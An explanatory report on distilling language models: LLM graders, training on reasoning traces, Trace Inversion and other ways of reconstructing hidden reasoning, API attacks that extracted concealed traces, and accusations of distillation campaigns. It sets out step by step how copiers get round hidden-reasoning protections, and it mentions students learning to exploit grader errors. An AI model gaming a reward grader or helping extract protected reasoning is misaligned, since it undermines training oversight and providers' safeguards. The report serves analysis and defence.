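The highest figures are for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model whose judgment anyone can already use. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 explained its reasoning before giving each score, and a copy trained on both the explanations and the scores agreed with it about which answer was better 88.6% of the time.

These figures measure agreement with the original grader, not the quality of a chatbot trained on the copied grades. A grader that gets one comparison in five wrong might still improve the student on average. But a student can learn to exploit a grader's errors, as happened with the frozen discriminator.

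AI companies use language models as graders when they train new ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek had one of its own models, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the team kept only pairs with a clear winner. The team then used the resulting 66,000 pairs to train a reward model for helpfulness. They used this reward only in the last 400 steps of training because the model being trained began to exploit it when they used it for longer. They didn't need a language model to grade mathematics and programming, since a program can check the final number or run the code.

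### The teacher as a writer of tasks

A teacher can write the questions too, as OpenAI's model did for Alpaca. This is most useful in fields with few good public questions. A copier can also ask for more questions like the ones the student gets wrong, instead of using queries on questions the student already answers correctly.

The evidence that generating questions works better than using a good existing set is mixed. Liu and colleagues compared several methods, including QEDKS, which expands a few starting questions through templates and follow-ups. The student trained with QEDKS gave the answers most similar to the teacher's, but it averaged 59.1% on the tests, two points below plain imitation on ready-made questions. It also became less accurate as the number of queries rose from 100 to 10,000. Sun and colleagues used Lion, which generates questions that are hard for the student, to copy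 graders, and it usually did worse than choosing questions at random.

### What reasoning traces changed

A reasoning trace contains the attempts, checks and corrections behind an answer, so training on traces gives a student model practice at every step, including noticing a mistake and going back. These examples of recovering from errors partly make up for the weakness of plain imitation.

Guo and colleagues trained six open-weight models only to imitate 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They were tested on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American contest for strong high school students, with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%. The six trained models scored between 28.9%, for one with 1.5 billion parameters, and 72.6%, for one with 32 billion. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 9.3%.

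The smallest student did worse than GPT-4o on the other two tests. It scored 33.8% against GPT-4o's 49.9% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and 16.9% against 32.9% on a programming test. The 32-billion-parameter student beat GPT-4o on all three tests.

In the same month, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, got a large gain from far fewer examples. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly from mathematics contests, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose API still returned traces then, write a trace and an answer for each. They tested two Qwen models on the questions, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check the answers, and removed every question that either model solved. They then chose 1,000 of the remaining questions from 50 fields, favouring those with long traces.

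Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or 7 chip-hours. At $3 an hour, that is about $20, not counting the Gemini queries. The table compares s1 with other models of 32 billion parameters from the period:

| Model | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 0 | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0% | 56.6% |
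| s1 with longer reasoning | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3% | 56.8% |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% | 58.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 62.1% |

To make s1 reason for longer, the software added the word "Wait" to the model's text when it tried to stop. This often led the model to check its work and find an error. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 56.7% on a test of 30 problems, which is only two more correct answers.

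The cheapest of these experiments cost less than a restaurant meal for two. The results are from 2025, and reasoning models have since improved a great deal, but the scores still show how much training on traces improved a student model over its starting point.

Providers now hide their models' reasoning traces, and in 2026 several teams turned to this problem. In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that student models trained on reconstructed traces can do as well as those trained on real ones.

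### Where these experiments had it easy

All the students started from capable base models. Qwen2.5-32B already solved a quarter of the AIME problems and 84% of an easier set. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA of 2023 would probably have gained much less from the same training.

Mathematics and programming also have answers that a program can check, so a copier can discard bad examples, measure progress easily, and continue with reinforcement learning after the imitation ends. Guo and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning on their student models but expected it to improve them substantially. A program cannot check legal advice or fiction in this way, so the copier has to rely on a grader or on people.

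The teachers were often open-weight models as well. DeepSeek distilled its own model and published the weights of both teacher and students. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B also learned from open-weight teachers. s1 used traces from Gemini, but its successor, s1.1, soon replaced them with traces from DeepSeek-R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Copying a closed model that shows only its final answers is harder, and the main evidence here that it works, from GAD, is based on judged chat responses rather than difficult problems.

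### Does distillation draw out abilities or add them?

A thousand traces of a few thousand tokens each come to several million tokens, about a millionth of the trillions that a base model reads in its first round of training. That seems too little text to teach a model mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the traces only activate an ability to reason that the base model already has from reading so much reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the same view of the s1 result.

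The best evidence that the student learns a way of working, rather than mathematics, is that only 53.6% of the answers in the s1 training set were correct. So many errors should have hurt the student badly if it was learning mathematics from the traces, but they matter less if it was learning to write at length, try another approach and check the result. Adding more of the same traces also made little difference. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours and raised the AIME score only from 50.0% to 53.3%, a difference of one problem.

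A model can also develop long reasoning without any traces to imitate. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers and a fixed format. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The web pages in its earlier training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have learned from those models indirectly. The team therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first reasoning models. It scored 22.3%, while its ordinary chat version scored 7.9%.

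Other results are difficult to explain if traces only activate abilities the student already has. Qwen2.5-32B reached 47.0% after the team gave it more than 10,000 steps of the same kind of reinforcement learning, while training on DeepSeek-R1's examples took the same base model to 72.6%. In early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, reinforcement learning brought no real improvement, as the models fell into repetition. Yet a 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 scored 55.5%. These students seem to have learned methods from the teacher that they wouldn't have found by themselves, at least not with that much training.

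A student model's ability also depends partly on its teacher. Muennighoff and colleagues report that s1.1 was better than s1, and the main change was replacing Gemini's reasoning traces with those of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. About 63% of the new answers were correct, so the gain might come from fewer errors or from better reasoning.

One way to test whether distillation adds new abilities is to let the student model try each problem hundreds of times before it is trained on the traces. If it sometimes solves everything that the distilled model can solve, the traces have only made good solutions more frequent. Muennighoff and colleagues ran a similar test, drawing up to 64 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and taking the most common one, but this never matched the accuracy of their distilled model, s1. Taking the most common answer discards correct ones that turn up only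 once or twice, so we can't tell from this result whether the ability was absent or just rare.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The first thousand traces seem mostly to change how a model uses what it knows, since the gain appears even when half of them are wrong. The further rise to 72.6% looks more like new skill, though no experiment has separated the effect of more examples from that of a stronger teacher. If traces only activate existing abilities, a company that wants to copy a closed model will do nearly as well with free traces from an open-weight model. If they also pass on new methods, the company has more reason to copy the strongest closed models.

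## Does hiding a model's reasoning prevent copying?

Hiding a model's reasoning makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it. A copier can train a second model to write plausible reasoning for the answers the provider still shows, then train the competing model on those answers and the invented reasoning. In one set of tests on small models, training on invented reasoning often produced about half the improvement that training on the real reasoning did. Most of that gain depended on the summaries that providers show in place of the full reasoning.

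### What customers now receive

In early 2025, users could read the full reasoning of some leading models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed its reasoning, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes, and Google's API returned the Gemini reasoning traces used to train the s1 model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since replaced the full reasoning with optional summaries, though customers still pay for the hidden tokens.

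The summaries leave out a lot. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, found that those of GPT-5.4 mini were typically about 590 tokens long, roughly a quarter of the length of the hidden reasoning. In one of their examples, the model had to find the number $k$ that makes $k\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$ parallel to $\mathbf{a}-3\mathbf{b}$, where $\mathbf{a}=(1,2)$ and $\mathbf{b}=(-3,2)$. The visible answer contains the whole calculation:

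$$\frac{k-3}{10}=\frac{2k+2}{-4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k=-\frac{1}{3}$$

The summary lists a few vague steps and contains no equations. The first step, "I'll compute k as a + b", isn't part of the solution.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, gives two reasons for guarding a model's reasoning. The reasoning can reveal information the model left out of its answer, and it can help others reproduce the model's abilities. Google had already reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning traces, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

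OpenAI published an experiment on the second reason in November. It trained student models from the same base model, some on a strong teacher's exact traces and others on only the summaries and final answers. The students with exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report. They were also ahead after a light round of reinforcement learning (O’Shei, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, 2026). So the traces are worth protecting. But the other students learned from the summaries without expanding them, which a determined copier would try to do first.

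### How Trace Inversion works

Zhang and colleagues developed a method of doing this, called Trace Inversion:

1. The copier collects questions, reasoning traces and answers from an open-weight model. Another model condenses each trace into a summary in the style of the closed model's summaries.
2. The copier trains a trace writer to produce the full trace from the question, the answer and the summary.
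3. The copier sends new questions to the closed model, and the trace writer invents reasoning for each answer that comes back.
4. The student trains on the questions, the invented reasoning and the closed model's answers.

The second step is ordinary imitation, except that the model sees the answer first and learns to write the working that leads to it.

The trace writer was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues took 20,000 questions from a public collection covering mathematics, science, programming and logic, and used half for the first step and half for the third. GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries cost $173. The open traces came either from DeepSeek-R1 or from a much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output.

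The two students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. MATH500 consists of 500 competition problems, and JEEBench tests physics, chemistry and mathematics at the level of India's engineering entrance exam. The scores are percentages:

| Training data | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 13.0 | 27.6 | 6.3 |
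| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 19.8 | 16.4 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| The weak model's own traces | 63.2 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 11.3 |
| Invented traces (writer trained on the weak model) | 73.2 | 48.3 | 31.6 | 16.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1's own traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |
| Invented traces (writer trained on DeepSeek-R1) | 76.0 | 52.4 | 43.7 | 19.9 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise two comparisons. Llama scored 52.4% on MATH500 when it learned from invented traces, compared with 16.4% when it learned from GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers. Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench when it learned from the output of a trace writer trained on the weak model, compared with 19.7% when it learned directly from the weak model's traces.

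### How much the students really gained

Both comparisons make the method look more powerful than it is. Llama scored 42.1% on MATH500 before any of this training, so the invented traces improved it by about 10 points, not 36. The larger figure comes from comparing it with a student whose score fell to 16.4% after training on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries. Those summaries list steps without showing the work, and a student that imitates them probably stops working through problems. With the invented traces, Qwen's JEEBench score rose only 3.3 points above its starting level.

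Training Qwen on answers without summaries also lowered its MATH500 score, from 71.2% to 68.4%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had already optimised it for this test, so further training could easily make it worse. Hiding the reasoning therefore hinders a copier who simply trains on whatever the API returns.

A copier training Llama would have done better without GPT-5.4 mini. Training on DeepSeek-R1's own traces, which anyone can generate, raised Llama's MATH500 score to 59.6%, 7 points higher than training on the invented traces did. R1 was about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, scoring 91.6% on MATH500 compared with 91.4%. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to help most when the closed model is much stronger than any model whose reasoning the copier can read.

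The results with the weak model come closest to that situation. Training raised Qwen's score by 2.0 points on MATH500 and 3.3 on JEEBench, and Llama's by 6.2 and 0.2. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since Zhang and colleagues report both 52.4% and 50.2% for what appears to be the same Llama set-up.

Even these gains may not all come from GPT-5.4 mini. The trace writer could already do mathematics, and it had learned from an open model how to write out reasoning. If it received correct solutions from a textbook instead of GPT-5.4 mini's answers, its traces might teach a student just as well. None of the comparisons in the table separates the trace writer's contribution from GPT-5.4 mini's.

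All the students remained far behind GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 85.1% on JEEBench. More data narrowed the gap in mathematics. Qwen scored 67.0% on MATH500 when trained on 5,000 of GPT-5.4 mini's answers, 77.6% with 10,000 and 80.8% with 15,000. The method did not improve programming. Qwen stayed at 28.9% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test on which GPT-5.4 mini scored 66.9%, and Llama got slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues think the invented reasoning was too mathematical in style to help with code.

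### Invented and real reasoning compared

Nobody outside OpenAI can check the invented traces against GPT-5.4 mini's real ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore also hid DeepSeek-R1's traces from the copier, then compared the real traces with the invented ones.

R1's real traces averaged 6,131 tokens. Those from the trace writer that had learned from the weak model averaged 4,972, or 81% as many. To measure overlap, the team combined two shares: $P$, the share of the invented trace's tokens that also appear in the real one, and $R$, the share of the real trace's tokens that appear in the invented one:

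$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If $P$ is 60% and $R$ is 47%, for example, $F_1$ is about 53%. The invented traces scored 52.8%. This overstates how close they are to the real ones, because any two solutions to the same problem share many words and symbols. An untrained Qwen model that was only told to write the reasoning scored 35.4%, although its traces were less than a sixth as long as the real ones. On a measure of how much of the text appears in the same order, the trained model scored only 24.8%, and the untrained one scored 17.6%.

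A student doesn't need the teacher's actual reasoning, because it can learn from any sound route to the answer. It can even learn from unsound ones, as s1 did from traces of which nearly half ended in a wrong answer. What the copier loses is easiest to see by comparing students trained on R1's real traces with students trained on invented ones, again using the writer that had learned from the weak model:

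| Training data | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
| Traces invented from answers only | 66.4 | 44.8 | 29.7 | 16.3 |
| Traces invented from answers and summaries | 71.8 | 50.2 | 36.3 | 24.2 |
| Real traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |

Real reasoning traces raised Qwen's JEEBench score by 15.4 points, and traces invented with the help of summaries raised it by 8.0. For Llama on MATH500, the gains were 17.5 and 8.1 points. In both cases, the invented traces produced about half the gain of the real ones. Llama's JEEBench score rose as much with invented traces as with real ones, while Qwen's MATH500 score barely changed with either.

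Without summaries, most of the benefit disappeared. A copier wants the student model to improve, but it barely did, and one of its four scores fell well below its starting point. Zhang and colleagues call this version of the attack "still effective" because it usually beat training on the answers alone. Withholding summaries would apparently make the attack much less useful, at least to a copier with only a weak open model to learn from.

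### Working from answers alone

Later work suggests that a better trace writer can work without summaries. Shen and colleagues trained theirs on traces from the open-weight model families DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen. For each question and answer, they paired the real trace with traces that other models had generated to fit the same answer, and trained the writer to prefer the real one. The writer has 4 billion parameters and needs no retraining for a new target model.

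The student, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, initially scored 15.0% on MATH500. It scored 33.2% after training on DeepSeek's answers with invented reasoning, and 23.0% after training with DeepSeek's real reasoning. Across four teachers and three tests of mathematics and science, invented reasoning led to higher scores than real reasoning in 10 of 12 comparisons. When the closed GPT-5.6 Luna was the teacher, adding invented reasoning to its answers raised the student's score by 6.4 points on MATH500 and 8.9 points on a test of school mathematics.

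An invented trace may suit a small student better because it leaves out the dead ends in R1's real traces. A writer that is given the answer can go straight to it. This can also be a weakness, since the student won't have the answer during a test and must find the right approach. Shen and colleagues cite work in which instructing a model to justify a known answer produced poor training data. In their own tests with DeepSeek's answers, the student scored between 18.4% and 24.8% on MATH500 with reasoning that other models wrote on request, compared with 33.2% with the trained writer's reasoning.

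The improvements partly reflect the student's low starting scores. Before training, it scored 0.2% on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test where guessing among four options would give 25%. It evidently wasn't producing usable answers, so some of its gains probably came from learning to answer in the expected form. When Shen and colleagues reran Trace Inversion with this student but without summaries, the student scored between 13.4% and 17.0% on MATH500, about the same as before training. This fits the weak results that Zhang and colleagues got from answers alone.

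*RECAST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process of reconstructing reasoning for copiers who see only final answers. One model writes a first-person solution from the question and the answer, and a second removes anything that would look odd in training data. The program produced reasoning for answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3. But the full test covered a single mathematics problem, and the team trained no student model on the results. RECAST therefore confirms that plausible reasoning is easy to generate, but not that a student would learn anything from it.

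### Reading the real reasoning

A copier who could read the hidden traces would not need to invent their own. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, August 2026) reports attacks that revealed hidden reasoning from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers told the companies about the flaw before publishing. All three acknowledged the report, and the researchers could not repeat the attacks afterwards.

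OpenAI's first fix was incomplete. The security firm Xint found a related gap, which OpenAI closed on October 23, according to *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026). OpenAI paid Xint a $6,000 reward. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei. Wang and colleagues tried three published extraction methods on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and recovered nothing. In one attempt, they paid for 9,949 tokens and received only a final answer. They used one interface and only one or two questions per method, so extraction may still have been possible by other routes.

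These results suggest that the known leaks are mostly closed. But a copier can keep any traces collected before a fix and train on them later.

### What hiding costs copiers and customers

The extra expense for a copier is small. Zhang and colleagues spent less than $200 querying GPT-5.4 mini and did all their training on eight graphics chips of a type Nvidia introduced in 2020. The loss of quality matters more, and it probably varies with the task. In the vector problem, the visible answer already contained every equation, so the trace writer only had to add the thinking around them. When a model works on a large program for hours and returns only the finished code, a trace writer has much less information to work from. None of these experiments covered that kind of work, where the strongest closed models are most valuable.

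Hiding a model's reasoning makes its mistakes harder for customers to diagnose. A copier can use invented reasoning as long as it leads plausibly to the answer, but a developer trying to find out why an AI agent deleted a file needs the agent's actual reasoning. O'Shei argues that the reasoning often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions, and that hiding it lets a faulty process run longer before anyone notices. Summaries are a poor substitute if they can describe steps that aren't in the solution, as GPT-5.4 mini's did.

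Hiding reasoning also deprives outside safety researchers of a source of evidence. In 2025 Anthropic called readable reasoning "a boon for AI safety researchers", although it warned in the same article that the reasoning doesn't always show what influenced a model's answer. Companies can still study their own models' full traces, but independent researchers have to rely on summaries, whatever access a company grants them, or open-weight models.

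## Have competing models been built this way?

Competing models have been built partly this way. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, has said that it used a Chinese model's output to train its own. American companies and security agencies accuse several Chinese developers of secretly doing the same with Claude, GPT and other closed models. There is strong evidence that these developers collected huge numbers of answers from closed models, and some of the developers probably trained their models on those answers. Nobody has shown how much of their models' ability comes from that training.

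### The accusations

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. It did not publish that evidence. On February 12, 2026, OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek had used distillation to free-ride on American models, according to Asia Times.

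Anthropic published a much more detailed accusation eleven days later. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax got answers from Claude to more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these requests, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, as a reward model does in reinforcement learning, and write out the reasoning behind finished answers. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

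The accusers describe similar access routes, mainly resellers that pass requests on through thousands of accounts opened with false identities or stolen payment details.

In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, also accused mostly China-based groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo to federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June Reuters saw a letter in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of the largest known distillation attack on the company, according to Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, figures that appear in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation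 of US Frontier Models*, an October report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank.

The dispute intensified in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally did better than Claude Opus 4.8 but worse than Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. The US government accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's model to develop K3 and of using banned Nvidia chips, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). Within hours of the accusation, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

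On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American models. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies said these companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement", and recommended defences to American providers.

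Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much higher counts the same month. It attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July. It also attributed 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the total Anthropic had reported for DeepSeek in February. Anthropic added Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime to the companies it accused.

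Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as their own models' answers. It said Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

On September 30, OpenAI described a campaign, begun in the first week of July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked a core group of the accounts involved to Moonshot but "did not offer hard evidence", according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026).

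### The replies

China's commerce ministry responded to the advisory the next day, calling its allegations groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times. A ministry spokesperson said distillation is a neutral technique that developers worldwide use to let models learn from one another, and accused the United States of applying a double standard to suppress competitors. The ministry promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li also pointed out that the agencies had published no evidence with the advisory.

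The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic and the American agencies agree. They object to distillation without permission. A company that opens accounts under false names to get answers it isn't allowed to buy is doing something different from a company distilling its own model, and the ministry's defence of the technique doesn't address this alleged fraud.

A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies had chosen to lobby rather than sue because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. As a result, no court has tested the evidence in these cases.

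DeepSeek has given the most specific denial. When Nature published the R1 paper in September 2025, it also released the reviewers' questions and the company's replies. DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model was trained on web pages containing text by other companies' models, which is true of almost any model trained on recent web pages. The denial covers only the original R1, so it doesn't address what DeepSeek did with Claude in 2026.

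The other companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them, and Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from Chen and Zhang in June. Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, who said that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". Tian is a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later.

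Some independent researchers also doubted the accusations about Kimi K3. Several said that nobody had shown evidence of distillation, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, South China Morning Post).

### An American model trained on a Chinese one

The charge of a double standard has some support. In July, Beijing said American companies had trained on Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). That month, Thinking Machines Lab released its Inkling model and said it had largely based the design on DeepSeek-V3. Asia Times reported that the lab had also started Inkling's post-training with synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

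This is distillation of a competitor's model, and Thinking Machines announced it openly. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so the company could run it on its own computers without fake accounts. The case confirms that American developers build on rivals' outputs, but not that they deceive rivals to get them. If Moonshot trained its models on Claude or GPT, as the American agencies say, Inkling may also have picked up abilities from those closed models through Kimi K2.5.

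### Did the companies collect the answers?

Almost all the public evidence of collection comes from the accusers. Anthropic says it identified the companies through IP addresses, payment methods, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other providers that had seen the same users. It says it also traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. But it has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified the counts.

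Anthropic also has a stake in the matter because it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In February, it cited the campaigns as a reason to keep those restrictions.

Some of the traffic may come from Chinese engineers who simply like using Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so an engineer there who wants help with code has to go through a reseller. SCSP cautions that using a reseller doesn't prove that a customer is distilling. Anthropic itself says that Alibaba used Claude to develop internal software, and the American agencies say the same of MiniMax.

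But ordinary use doesn't explain the requests Anthropic describes. Alibaba's software added the same instruction to each request, telling Claude to write its reasoning between special tags before answering. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million requests a day, or about one per account every 100 seconds around the clock. Another company, which Anthropic doesn't name, sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. It then ran a larger campaign using the tricks that worked.

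OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns against their own models in February, as Lawfare noted. The three companies compete with one another, and the American government has since made the same accusation. They could all be wrong about a particular account or company, but they are much less likely to have all mistaken ordinary use for large-scale collection.

### Did they train on them?

A provider can see a customer's requests but normally can't see what the customer does with the answers. In some of these cases, though, the companies also used Claude to prepare the training. Anthropic says that SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and launch and monitor training runs. Zhipu had Claude clean up reasoning traces taken from Claude, in what Anthropic counted as 770,609 exchanges over ten days. Xiaomi used Claude to turn long conversations into tidier training examples.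 If these descriptions are accurate, Anthropic saw the data being prepared for training.

Anthropic also says that Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 this way. It doesn't explain how it knows, and Alibaba has not published the training data for anyone to check.

The government's advisory is weaker on this point because some of its details don't fit together. The agencies list twelve models whose outputs DeepSeek allegedly used "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Eight of the twelve came out later, as these release dates show:

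| Alleged teacher | Released |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash previews | March–April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

DeepSeek could not have used any of these to train the R1 it released in January 2025, though it could have used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The remaining two names, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match any OpenAI models. The agencies may have meant smaller versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

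The agencies may also have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025, V3.1 in August and V3.2 later that year. That would make most of the list possible, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the agencies give. The errors suggest that the agencies compiled the list carelessly, but they don't show that the accusation is false. The list's section on Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gave away.

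The agencies say that Moonshot took "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but so far this doesn't match Anthropic's account. Anthropic says that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or its more powerful Mythos models. The only attempt to distill Fable that it describes is by Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards. In Moonshot's case, Anthropic says that the relayed requests went mostly to Opus. The government may have information that Anthropic lacks or hasn't published.

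### Signs of Claude in Kimi and GLM

The accused companies don't publish their training data, so Panfilov and colleagues looked for signs of distillation in the models themselves. In an appendix to their paper, they compared the reasoning of several open-weight models with hidden reasoning they had recovered from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol before the providers closed the leak.

In their main test, they made Kimi K3 begin its reasoning with the first 1% of a Claude Opus reasoning trace, often only four or five tokens. Kimi K3 then finished the reasoning and wrote the answer freely. If it had learned from Claude's reasoning, a few words in Claude's style might lead it to reproduce other habits it had learned at the same time.

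The team used 30 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. They generated many answers to each one, picked those closest to Opus's answer, and measured how many single words and short phrases the two had in common. They ran the same test on Inkling for comparison. Then they swapped openings between Kimi K3 and Inkling, to see whether words from any other model would have the same effect:

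| Model tested | Opening taken from | Science and maths: own opening | Science and maths: borrowed opening | Other subjects: own opening | Other subjects: borrowed opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | 0.160 | 0.305 | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | 0.205 | 0.217 | 0.239 | 0.241 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | 0.337 | 0.359 | 0.263 | 0.272 |
| Inkling | Kimi K3 | 0.411 | 0.414 | 0.306 | 0.320 |

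Each number shows how much an answer overlaps with that of the model that supplied its opening. Starting Kimi K3's answers with a few tokens from Opus nearly doubled their overlap with Opus's in science and mathematics, and the overlap rose on 29 of the 30 questions. No other pairing produced a statistically significant change. The team ran Kimi K3 through an outside hosting company, so Moonshot's alleged practice of passing off Claude's answers as Kimi's can't explain the result.

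Without a prompt in Claude's style, however, Kimi K3 wrote less like Opus than Inkling did. Its overlap with Opus in science and mathematics was 0.160, compared with 0.205 for Inkling. Any influence from Claude therefore appears only after such a prompt.

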